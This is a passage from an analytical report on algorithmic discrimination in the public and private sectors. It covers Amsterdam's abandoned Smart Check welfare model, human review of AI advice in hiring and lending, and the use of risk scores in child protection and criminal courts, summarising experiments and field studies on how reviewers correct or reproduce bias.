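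The city's interpretation was more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, its final evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Neither interpretation is based on a proper comparison, because the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot and nobody knows how they would have treated the same applicants. The city could have compared the two methods directly if it had randomly sent half the applications to caseworkers.

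### Why the city stopped

In early November 2023, de Zwart advised the city to end the project, because it risked automating unequal treatment and the city had not shown that it was useful enough to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate, and he thought it would be very hard to defend continuing if the algorithm turned out to be heavily biased. The project manager, Paul de Koning, would have preferred about another year of testing. The city council backed the alderman in April 2024. The city estimated that the work had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

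Supporters of careful process can fairly count this as a success. The city chose a fairness metric, measured the results, opened the model to journalists and stopped before putting it into regular use. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its own welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. Another Dutch municipality, Nissewaard, stopped only after putting a welfare algorithm into use. The research institute TNO had found that the program gave different results for the same input, according to an answer to questions in the Tweede Kamer (2021), the lower house of the Dutch parliament.

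Live results, and an alderman willing to act on them, ended the project. The written assessments deserve less of the credit, because the project passed all of them. The public register still states that the model treats groups more equally than the old method on almost all sensitive characteristics and picks out cases better than staff do. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, Weerts explains that discrimination is hard to rule out in advance because it can only really be established after it has happened. That is a reason to treat a pilot as part of the assessment and to decide beforehand which results would end it.

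Stopping also did not make the treatment of applicants any fairer. Amsterdam went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased, and by June 2025 it had repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, said that abandoning the model was also a decision to return to a flawed process. The city had demanded near-certainty from the model but nothing comparable from its staff. Not deploying the model was defensible given such weak evidence of any benefit, and it avoided a new source of discrimination, but by itself it does not reduce the discrimination that already existed.

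### Participation without power

Critics of participation argue that it can make a project look legitimate without giving anyone the power to change its course. Smart Check supports their argument. The people closest to the applicants opposed it a year before the pilot, and the city went ahead. The city's research platform nevertheless concludes that citizen participation "played a crucial role" in development. According to the published decision (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024), the city abolished the Participation Council in January 2024 because an evaluation had found that the participation system was not working properly. That explanation does not connect the abolition with Smart Check.

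Advice may have influence even when it isn't binding. The council got variables removed and put its objections on record, and city councillors later shared many of its concerns. A city also has reasons to hesitate before giving such a body a veto. The council's members were not elected, and 15 people can't represent all of the city's roughly 35,000 welfare recipients. De Koning doubted that the council would ever have supported the project, whatever the evidence.

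The critics have the stronger case on Smart Check, because the council could improve the model but could not make anyone answer its main objection. Short of granting a full veto, the city could have required a public vote by its elected councillors whenever the people affected advised against a system. Instead, councillors learned of Smart Check only in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start the pilot. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), sent to the city's audit office that October, the city's executive promised that high-risk algorithms would in future come to it for approval. This makes senior politicians responsible but gives claimants no new power.

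Participation can also change which problem an organisation tries to solve. Members of the council and other advocates cared more about the cost of living, the burden of documenting every change in circumstances, and the city's distrust of claimants. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Such a system might still make biased mistakes, but the people wrongly selected would receive an unnecessary letter instead of being investigated.

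### The study nobody has done

No published study appears to compare outcomes for affected people with and without an impact assessment, or with and without participation. Even evidence on the more basic question of how public-sector AI behaves inside real organisations is limited, according to Galdón-Clavell (2026).

A government planning many similar systems could run a randomised trial in which some projects get only the usual legal checks, some also get an impact assessment, and some get an assessment plus a panel of affected people with the power to stop the project. Researchers would measure wrongful investigations, or wrongly refused benefits, among applicants in each group. They would need to include applicants to services where the project was abandoned, since those people still face whatever process remains. As with a trial of fairness teams, one organisation would probably have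 too few projects, so several governments would need to pool theirs.

Existing rules may offer a cheaper way to test impact assessments. Comparing systems just above and just below a cut-off between Canada's impact levels may be unreliable, because departments answer the questions themselves and can aim for the lower level. Article 27 of the EU AI Act is more promising because, once it applies, public employers that screen applicants with high-risk AI will have to write an assessment, while most private employers will not. Researchers could compare how impact ratios change in the two sectors, provided they start collecting the figures before the duty takes effect.

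## Human review of algorithmic advice in hiring and lending

Impact assessments often list human review as a safeguard. Amsterdam, for example, put three employees between its welfare model and a final decision. In hiring and lending, the reviewer is usually a recruiter or loan officer who sees a model's recommendation before deciding. An *override* is a human decision that departs from the recommendation. Review makes outcomes fairer only if reviewers override discriminatory recommendations and accept the rest.

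### What the law expects of reviewers

*Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) gives three reasons to expect human review to make decisions fairer. Reviewers may catch the model's errors and biases. They can be held accountable for the decision, which software cannot. They can also consider a person's circumstances, as a teacher might after learning that a failing student is looking after siblings.

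Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems, including many that screen job applicants or score borrowers. Like the Act's duty to assess impacts, this requirement will not apply before December 2027. The stated aim of the oversight is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including the right not to be discriminated against.

The AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider that develops a system and the employer or bank that uses it (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*). The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, and must enable them to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The employer or bank must assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence.

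This division leaves a gap, because a provider can put a warning on the screen but cannot stop an employer from giving each recruiter 300 files a day. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that automation bias has organisational as well as technical causes, yet only the provider has a duty to promote awareness of it. Breaches would also be hard to prove, since nobody may know what the correct decision was.

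The European Data Protection Supervisor (2025), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, sets a more demanding standard, calling oversight "effective" only if it improves outcomes, for example by preventing harm or promoting fairness. According to *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2025), a summary of the guidance by the law firm Fox Rothschild, reviewers need the power to override the system's decisions, the information to understand them, and freedom from fear of repercussions. Reviewers who have all three may still choose the wrong recommendations to override.

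Reviewers can fail by following bad advice. If a model recommends 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 equally qualified women, a recruiter who accepts every recommendation reproduces the whole gap. Reviewers can also fail by rejecting good advice selectively. A recruiter who overrides more recommendations of women than of men creates a gap that the model did not have. The only psychological bias the Act names is automation bias, so it does not mention selective rejection. A remedy for one failure may worsen the other. For instance, telling recruiters to be more sceptical of a model gives those who prefer men another reason to reject the women it recommends.

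### An experiment with 1,411 professionals

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested for both failures in 2023. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) presents the results.

The researchers first needed applicants whose true performance they knew. In February 2023, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, as a stand-in for doing a job, and got 61 right on average. Each also received a loan of 100 tokens, worth €4.30, which an imaginary investment turned into 300. They chose how much to return, and on average returned 108.

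The researchers then trained AI models to predict which applicants would do best at each task. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score based on a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

That summer, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in the two countries each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Human resources staff earned more if the person they hired completed more sums, and bankers earned what the borrower returned. Some decided alone, while others saw an AI's grade for each applicant and how each characteristic had contributed to it. The researchers warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and told users of the fair AI that relying on it would ensure that they did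 not.

| Condition | Professionals | Effect of gender on choices | Effect of nationality on choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 460 | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | 474 | Bias disappeared | Bias not reduced |
| Generic AI | 477 | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

Professionals followed the fair and the generic AI about equally, but did not follow either very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following either AI. Still, the generic AI's advice turned a preference for women into a preference for men, so advice can change the direction of discrimination even if reviewers often ignore it.

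The warning apparently did not make people more cautious about the generic AI. This is discouraging for Article 14, although the warning was about discrimination rather than relying too much on machines. The payments may also have counteracted the warning, because the professionals earned money for picking good performers, whatever their gender, and the generic models were more accurate (about 92 per cent in the researchers' tests, compared with 84.5 per cent for the fair ones). An employer that judges recruiters only by how well their hires perform creates a similar incentive.

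The evidence is weaker for Gaudeul and colleagues' conclusion that professionals overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences. Before the task, the professionals said which kinds of applicant they favoured, and these preferences affected their choices. But the effect was about the same with the fair AI, the generic AI and no AI.

Thirteen of the professionals later took part in interviews and group sessions. They saw their role as representing their employer, were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, and put the company's interests before their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override, and feedback on whether decisions had turned out well. Thirteen volunteers cannot represent a profession, but their answers suggest that people may not use their power to override if their employer doesn't want them to.

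### What "fair" meant

The fair AI was fair only in that it left out gender and nationality. The researchers had first tried software that adjusts data and models to reduce bias, but could not get satisfactory results for both attributes at once.

A model that does not use gender can still recommend men and women at different rates. Suppose that it recommends half of applicants with high incomes and a tenth of the others, and that half of the men but a quarter of the women have high incomes. It will recommend 30 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women, an impact ratio of 0.67.

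The experiment would not have detected this kind of disadvantage, because the analysis compared applicants who were alike in income, education, age and interview score. The finding that the fair AI removed gender bias means only that gender no longer affected choices between otherwise similar applicants. Men and women may still have had different chances of getting the job or the loan.

The theory of Gillis and colleagues may help explain why the nationality bias persisted. They argued that a model that ignores a characteristic gives people no information to correct a false belief about it. But the same reasoning would predict that the gender bias also persisted, and it didn't.

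### Biased advice about equally qualified candidates

In an American experiment published in 2025, reviewers followed biased advice much more closely. Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI*, analysed the choices of 528 people recruited online, most of whom had little or no experience of hiring. Participants had four minutes to read five men's CVs and pick three for interview. Four of the men were equally qualified. Two of these were white, and the other two were either both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth man was unqualified and was included to check that participants were paying attention. Anyone who left him out had to choose two men from one group and one from the other.

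Each participant did this first without AI and then with advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased, in random order. The bias favoured white candidates for some participants and non-white candidates for others. For the moderate level, the researchers copied the bias they had measured in three language models that rank CVs. The analysis covers 1,526 shortlists for 16 occupations. The results for the eight better-paid occupations, such as nurse practitioner and sales engineer, were as follows:

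| AI advice | AI recommendations favouring white candidates | Shortlists with a white majority |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severely biased towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased towards non-white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased towards non-white candidates | 0% | 9% |

When the AI's bias was moderate, reviewers reproduced it almost exactly. Without AI they had favoured neither group, so in this experiment the biased advice created the disparity.

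Participants' opinions of the AI did not reliably protect them from its bias. Among those who called its recommendations unimportant, severe bias that matched common stereotypes changed choices by 4 per cent on average, but severe bias in the opposite direction changed them by 49 per cent. Kyra Wilson told HR Dive that people were "perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases" unless these were obvious. This explanation fits the results but comes from an exploratory analysis.

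The two experiments differ in too many ways to show why people followed the advice more closely in the American one. The European participants were professionals with money at stake, and they were warned about discrimination when they used the generic AI. They also chose between applicants with different qualifications. The Americans had little time and no such warning, and their candidates were equally good, so following the advice didn't mean choosing a weaker one. Their behaviour is probably a better guide to close decisions than to choices between a strong applicant and a weak one. But close decisions are common when many qualified people apply for a few places.

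### Earlier experiments with fairer advice

Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, tested whether reordering a list of candidates could help women. They asked 1,079 online participants to act as employers. For each of three jobs, participants saw ten candidates, seven men and three women, and chose four in order of preference. The candidates' records came from TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. Some participants saw TaskRabbit's own ranking, which placed most of the women in the bottom half. Others saw a random order or a "fair" ranking that put the women second, fourth and sixth.

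| Job | Women as first choice, TaskRabbit order | Women as first choice, fair order | Women among the four chosen, TaskRabbit order | Women among the four chosen, random order | Women among the four chosen, fair order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving assistance | 10.3% | 27.7% | 23.3% | 27.3% | 28.5% |
| Event staffing | 15.6% | 28.7% | 29.9% | 30.5% | 32.4% |
| Shopping | 20.7% | 27.8% | 28.5% | 31.3% | 32.9% |

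The fair ranking mainly moved women up participants' lists and had less effect on how many women they chose. For moving and shopping jobs, a random order produced most of the increase in women chosen, so dropping the original ranking accounted for much of the benefit.

Sühr and colleagues conclude that fair ranking is less effective where employers persistently prefer one sex, as they did for moving assistance. Their figures support a narrower conclusion. The fair ranking raised women's share most for moving jobs, but that share started so low that it remained the lowest of the three job types. When the researchers swapped the candidates' sexes, so that three men competed with seven women, men made up 30.9 per cent of those chosen for moving jobs under the fair ranking.

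The effect of the fair ranking also depended on the candidates' records. In one set of candidates for moving jobs, the women had experience similar to the men's, and the fair ranking raised the women's share of the four places from 11.9 to 21.6 per cent. In another set, most of the men had completed many more tasks than the women, and the women's share rose only from 16.5 to 18.4 per cent. Some participants also followed their own ideas of fairness, choosing fewer women for one job and then making up for it in another.

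Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, found that the type of model also affects how people use its advice. Participants made 38,400 judgements about which people in a set of short biographies had a given occupation, such as surgeon or teacher. Two of the models had similar accuracy on their own, at 78 to 89 per cent, and participants saw the same screen with both. People got 66 to 75 per cent right with the simpler model but 61 to 70 per cent with the more complex one. Some models reduced gender bias in the joint decisions and others increased it. People who followed a model's advice less could be less accurate but also less biased.

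### Review in real recruitment

The experiments used invented stakes, and most used amateurs. The records from Jobindex, the Danish job portal, show what professional recruiters did with real vacancies. In the 37,070 vacancies where recruiters looked at the model's list before searching for themselves, Kaya and Bogers found these impact ratios for women:

| Group of candidates | Women's impact ratio |
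|---|---|
| The model's top recommendations | 0.71 |
| Candidates whom recruiters contacted from the model's list | 0.79 |
| Candidates whom recruiters found by searching afterwards | 0.88 |
| All the candidates whom recruiters contacted | 0.85 |

In the 21,695 vacancies where recruiters ignored the list, the ratio was 0.81. Since recruiters chose when to use the list, the difference between 0.81 and 0.85 may reflect different kinds of job. The rise from 0.71 to 0.79 is better evidence that review helped, because both figures come from the same vacancies and list.

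Jobindex's recruiters may have corrected the model's bias because Jobindex now masks candidates' names and photographs. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the model learned this bias from a time when recruiters could still see both in search results. If so, the improvement depended on masking and may not occur where recruiters can see a candidate's name and face.

The ratios compare all the women and men in the CV database, whether or not they were qualified for a vacancy. Among the occupations most dominated by one sex, the ratio ranges from 0.37 in telecommunications to 3.19 in hairdressing and personal care. Only 2.7 per cent of the variation in fairness between vacancies came from differences between recruiters, so at Jobindex, at least, replacing or retraining a few unusually biased recruiters would achieve little.

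### What might improve review

Improving the advice has the best experimental support. The fair AI and the fair ranking both changed people's choices, although both are model-level interventions. These studies experimentally tested only one change to the review process itself, a bias exercise.

Wilson and colleagues had some participants take an implicit association test before choosing candidates and others take it afterwards. The test, which many employers use in training on unconscious bias, takes about five minutes and measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. Taking it first shifted choices against common stereotypes by about 13 per cent. Participants who did so were more likely to choose Black and Hispanic men for high-status jobs but less likely to choose Asian men for low-status ones, which would have hurt some minority applicants.

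The evidence for even this shift is limited. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. The exercise's effect was not detectably different when the AI was biased, so the experiment does not show that it helps people resist biased advice in particular. Participants chose candidates immediately after the exercise, so the experiment did not test whether the effect lasts.

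Written override criteria are still a proposal. The Joint Research Centre's interviewees asked for them, and EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends clear guidelines on when and how to override. One idea from the centre's workshops is to reserve overrides for matters that only a person can judge. A bank might let a loan officer override a refusal if the applicant's income record is out of date, but not because the applicant "seems unreliable". The officer would record the reason so that a colleague could check it. But the interviewees saw judging such soft qualities as their main strength, so strict criteria would remove the discretion they value most, while loose ones would let a biased officer justify almost any decision.

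EU Policy Lab also proposes giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. Data on outcomes could show which acceptances were mistakes, but usually not which rejections were. If a loan officer rejects an applicant the algorithm recommended, the bank never learns whether that applicant would have repaid. It could find out by approving a small random sample of these applicants anyway, though some of the loans would go unpaid.

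Feedback also has to measure fairness if it is to improve it. Jobindex's recruiters can see what share of the candidates they contact respond positively, but this share barely correlated with the fairness of their lists (0.07). Fairness improved over the 27 months in vacancies where recruiters used the model's list, and Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters had learned the model's strengths and weaknesses. However, the model's own recommendations also became fairer without being retrained. The mix of people in the CV database had probably changed, which could explain some or all of the improvement.

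Another proposal is for employers to monitor overrides by counting how often each reviewer rejects recommended men and recommended women. An employer would need about 200 recommended applicants of each sex in a reviewer's records to reliably detect that the reviewer rejects 10 per cent of the men and 20 per cent of the women. A busy recruiter might handle that many in a year, but for smaller demographic groups the employer would have to combine the records of many reviewers.

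Counting overrides also cannot reveal automation bias. A recruiter who accepts every recommendation from a biased model has an override rate of zero for every group, which looks fair. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues that organisations should continuously assess whether human control works, and warns that oversight could otherwise make matters worse for the people affected. To assess this, an employer needs the impact ratios of the final decisions as well as the override rates. It could also include a few test files with deliberately biased recommendations and check whether reviewers object to them.

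## Human discretion in child protection and criminal courts

Recruiters at Jobindex corrected some of their model's bias, while participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment mostly copied the bias of theirs. The stakes are higher in child protection and criminal courts, where professionals make thousands of real decisions using a risk score they can depart from. Social workers in a Colorado county seem to have used a score to protect children better, and may also have reduced a racial disparity. Judges in Kentucky used their discretion in a way that widened a racial disparity.

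### How a child protection hotline works

Teachers, police officers and relatives phone hotlines to report suspected child abuse or neglect. Social workers then decide, often within minutes, whether to "screen in" each report, which means sending an investigator to the home. A child can die if they ignore a real case, but an investigation can be intrusive and traumatic, and a few end with a court removing the child. Black children in the US are 88 per cent more likely than white children to face an investigation, according to figures cited in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026).

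*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a post by the research lab GroupLens, describes one such decision. A relative had reported that a couple were using cocaine in a filthy house and leaving their one-year-old unsupervised. The parents' records showed earlier drug problems. But a visitor had found that the house was clean, the mother had been sober for a year and was at home full-time, and the father had a job, although he said he was using drugs again.

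The child protection risk tools in Colorado and Pennsylvania use past reports and other public data to estimate the chance that a court will remove the child within two years, then convert it to a score from 1 to 20. In the Colorado tool, a score of 1 means a chance below 0.5 per cent, 15 means 14 per cent and 20 means 48 per cent. That tool does not use the new allegation, so workers always have information that the score leaves out. The law also limits how far workers can follow the score. They must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history, and they cannot investigate a high-scoring family over something that is not legally abuse or neglect.

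Removal is an imperfect measure of danger because the caseworkers and courts who decide on it may be biased, but the alternatives can be worse. The first version of Pennsylvania's tool also predicted whether anyone would report the family again. The county dropped this target because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect, according to *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), a report by its human services department.

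A 2021 survey by the American Civil Liberties Union, cited in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), found that 26 states had considered using predictive analytics in child welfare and 11 were using it.

### The Colorado trial

*Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial that ran from November 2020 to March 2022 in one of Colorado's largest counties and covered 4,681 children. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to read new reports, look up the family's history and decide unanimously what to do. The researchers randomly assigned households to two groups, and teams could see the children's scores for only one of them. Teams did not have to consult or follow the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73 per cent of the cases where it was available.

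The main outcome came from hospital records, which the agency does not control. Grimon and Mills counted six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment, including injuries, exposure to drugs and avoidable emergency visits, and combined them into an index of harm. Access to the score lowered the index by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Children whom courts removed during the trial had an index 0.46 standard deviations higher than the rest. Injury admissions fell by 21 per cent, from about 0.17 to 0.13 per child, but this narrowly missed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.068).

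The trial is good evidence of a benefit but leaves its size uncertain. Grimon and Mills registered the six kinds of visit in advance, but not how they would combine them. Most other ways of combining them give a similar result, although a simple count of distinct visits gives a weaker one (p = 0.10). An earlier draft reported a 29 per cent fall in injury admissions.

### Results for Black children

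Without the score, teams investigated Black children about 20 percentage points more often than other children. The gap was concentrated among children with scores below the median. Grimon and Mills' regression results imply these investigation rates:

| Children | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Black, low score | 69% | 32% |
| Other, low score | 27% | 30% |
| Black, high score | 43% | 41% |
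| Other, high score | 32% | 31% |

Access to the score almost eliminated the gap among low-scoring children but barely changed it among high-scoring ones. (The paper's text gives the original gap among low-scoring children as 60 points, but its regression table implies 43.) A plausible explanation is that a low score made workers question an assumption they had not noticed making.

However, the trial included only 170 Black children, under 4 per cent of the sample, and some of the groups behind these percentages may contain as few as 23 children. Siblings also share a decision, so the number of independent decisions was smaller. Teams without the score investigated low-scoring Black children more often than high-scoring ones. This unexpected pattern may partly be due to chance.

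The result also depends on the method of analysis. It is statistically significant when Grimon and Mills divide children at the median score and use the agency's records of race. It is not significant when they add hospital records of race, or when they use the full 1–20 score, which is the analysis they registered in advance. Across all scores, the gap between Black and other children fell from 20 points to 7, but that change was not significant either.

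The evidence on harm is weaker. Without the score, Hispanic children, girls and children from low-income families had significantly worse hospital outcomes than other children. The estimates suggest that access to the score cut these gaps by 55 to 82 per cent, but none of the reductions is statistically distinguishable from zero. For Black children, the estimated gap fell by 0.23 standard deviations with a standard error of 0.38, so the data are compatible with a large increase or a large decrease. Earlier versions of the paper reported that the reductions were jointly significant, but Grimon and Mills have since traced that result to a software command that mishandled their variables.

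Grimon and Mills argue that the data are still informative. If a policymaker initially considers every change between a 200 per cent reduction and a 200 per cent increase equally likely, the results mostly rule out a worsening for Hispanic, female and low-income children. Grimon and Mills do not make this claim for Black children. The trial also cannot establish that investigating fewer low-scoring Black children was safe. It detected no increase in harm, but it included so few of these children that it could have missed an increase.

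### What the teams added to the score

The teams investigated about 30 per cent of reports whether or not they could see the score, and seeing it did not lead them to investigate high-scoring children more often, so they were not simply following it. But they chose better when they had it. Among the children they decided not to investigate, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the score was available, though this was significant only at the 10 per cent level. Among those they did investigate, the share in whom investigators found injuries rose from about 6 to 11 per cent.

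One reason not to follow the score is that a high-risk child won't necessarily benefit from another visit. Investigators had already visited 30 per cent of the highest-scoring children in the previous year. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers from having to piece together a family's history, which left them more attention for the new allegation. The teams' notes fit this explanation. When the score was available, the notes were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and more likely to use words such as "new", "prior" or "immediate". The fall in harm came almost entirely from difficult cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty.

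Discussion may also have helped, since a worker who wanted to dismiss a score or follow it blindly had to persuade several colleagues. Some of the harm gaps fell more with larger teams. But the researchers didn't assign team sizes at random, and a team made the decision for every child in the trial, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the group from that of the score.

The law ruled out testing the algorithm on its own, so Grimon and Mills simulated it. They ranked the children whose scores the teams had not seen and assumed that the algorithm would select the top 30 per cent for investigation. Where the teams had made the same choice, the outcome was known. Where only the teams had chosen to investigate, the researchers assumed, in the algorithm's favour, that the child would have been no worse off without the investigation. For children whom only the algorithm would have selected,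 they tried a range of possible benefits. Even with the assumption in its favour, the algorithm alone did not clearly outperform teams that could see the score.

The simulation is more informative about who would be investigated, since that requires no guess about benefits. Following the algorithm alone would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than teams investigated without it. Its scores depend heavily on past contact with child protection, so families with more past contact tend to score higher. Gaps by race, ethnicity, sex and income were smaller when teams had the score than under the algorithm alone, although some of the differences were imprecise. In this county, the score may have corrected the workers' treatment of Black children, while the workers avoided extra investigations of Hispanic and poor families.

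Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman (2022) tested a similar tool at another agency in a second randomised trial. According to Grimon and Mills, the trial found some change in investigation rates, but the pandemic disrupted it and it was too small to detect effects on children.

### Allegheny County: workers against the tool alone

Research on Pennsylvania's tool avoids the problem of small numbers. Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. Over half of the county's reports involve a Black child, although 13.5 per cent of residents are Black. One screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor reviews the recommendation. If a child aged 16 or under is on the report and the highest score in the household is above 17, the default is to investigate, and only a supervisor can approve a different decision. The tool affects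 only reports of neglect and similar concerns, because state law requires an investigation of every report classed as abuse.

In a study with the same title as the GroupLens post, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) compared the workers' decisions with those the tool would have made alone. In April 2022, the county told them their data contained errors, including misidentified children, and sent a corrected set. In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated every calculation.

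| Share of children screened in | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data, tool alone | 71.0% | 51.0% | 20.0 points |
| Original data, workers with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9.0 points |
| Corrected data, tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Corrected data, workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Corrected data, workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |

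The main finding held in the corrected data, where workers still produced a much smaller gap than the tool would have. But the tool, which was 4.5 points more accurate than the workers in the original data, was 2 points less accurate in the corrected data. Stapleton and colleagues now think the analysis is not enough to determine which is better.

The correction also made the comparison less even. In the original data, the simulated tool and the workers selected similar shares of Black and white children combined for investigation (62 and 58 per cent). In the corrected data, the tool would have selected 59 per cent, while the workers selected only 47. Selecting more children can in itself widen the gap between Black and white children, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. If the tool had selected only children in its top band, about 27 per cent of the total, it would have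 selected 32.5 per cent of Black children and 20.8 per cent of white children, a gap of 11.7 points compared with the workers' 7.1.

The last row of the table shows that the gap was 7.8 points before the tool and 7.1 points with it, so on these figures the workers mainly stopped the tool from making things worse. The same researchers could therefore credit the workers with reducing disparities and still criticise the tool. In an investigation carried by the Pulitzer Center, Stapleton said, "It's not decreasing the impact among Black families."

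### Before and after the tool

Rittenhouse and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about the tool. They used 79,725 neglect reports from 2010 to 2019 to compare the gap in investigation rates between Black and white families before and after the tool was introduced. Before the tool, screeners were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report that involved a Black child, and this gap then fell by 3.3 points. Among reports with the same score and similar details, the gap was 6.4 points and fell by 3.1. The gap in removals within three months of a report also fell, by about 1.7 points or nearly half, though this estimate is significant only at the 10 per cent level.

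They call the comparison with the tool alone "purely theoretical" because the county never meant the tool to decide by itself. The objection is fair if the question is whether adopting the tool helped Black families. But the comparison is useful for asking what would happen if workers began to follow every score. The two sets of findings are compatible, because a tool can slightly improve human decisions and still do worse than people on its own.

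Rittenhouse and colleagues find a larger reduction in the gap than the 0.7 points in Stapleton and colleagues' figures. They count reports rather than children, cover more years and adjust for the type of allegation, any of which could explain the difference. Their yearly estimates suggest that the gap dropped sharply when the tool came into use and then rebounded. The drop lasted only among high-scoring reports.

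Workers had the least discretion over those high-scoring reports. Among them, the racial gap fell by 6.0 points from 9.2, mostly under the default to investigate. Suppose screeners investigate 75 per cent of high-scoring reports about Black children and 65 per cent of those about white children. If a default raises these rates to 92 and 88 per cent, the gap shrinks from 10 points to 4, but more families of both races are investigated.

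This is an improvement only if the extra investigations help children. NCCPR (2019), an advocacy group that has often criticised the tool, accepted that it had reduced the disparity in investigations but thought it had done so in the worst possible way. Rittenhouse and colleagues reply with evidence on missed cases, which they define as children whom screeners did not refer for investigation but whom a court removed from home within six months. The rate of missed cases fell by 22 per cent for white children and 11 per cent for Black children. Unnecessary investigations also became less common overall, although more investigations of high-scoring reports ended without a removal. These measures rely on removals, which carry the same risk of bias as the tool's target.

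Two of the three researchers, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, disclose that they built the tool under contract to the county, which is a reason to look for independent evaluations. The county commissioned one from Stanford University, and Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) studied the tool's first 17 months in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*. In Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation on Allegheny Family Screening Tool Released* (2019), officials presented the results as showing improved accuracy and reduced racial disparities. Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023) gave a less favourable account, noting that part of the gain in accuracy faded and that the evaluation found no "large or consistent" differences between racial groups.

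In a follow-up, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023) compared about 20,000 children from after the county updated the tool with about 31,000 from before it had one. They found that racial differences generally narrowed at the screening stage, but over the next 180 days some differences narrowed and others widened. They could not fully separate the tool's effects from those of policy changes or the pandemic. Together, the evaluations make it likely that racial differences at screening narrowed modestly, but they can't rule out another cause, because the county introduced the tool for everyone at once.

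### Judges who depart from risk scores

In criminal courts, discretion has more often worked against already disadvantaged groups. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. The default for defendants with low or moderate scores became release without a cash payment, but judges could override it. Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, found that the racial gap in these decisions grew after the reform. Judges in whiter counties adopted the new default more readily. Individual judges were also more likely to override it for a moderate-risk Black defendant than for a similar white one.

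Such a reform can help both Black and white defendants and still widen the gap between them. For example, if judges used to release 27 of 100 Black defendants and 30 of 100 white defendants without cash bail, and now release 60 and 70, the gap has grown from 3 to 10 percentage points, and the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate has fallen from 0.90 to 0.86.

Virginia's judges departed from risk scores for a different reason, which was a conflict over goals. The state gives judges the scores when they sentence people for certain non-violent crimes, to help identify those who could safely be kept out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, but found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges systematically showed leniency to young defendants, who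 tend to get high scores because young people reoffend more. Many judges think that young people are less to blame for what they do. A judge who followed the score strictly would have predicted reoffending better but punished people for being young.

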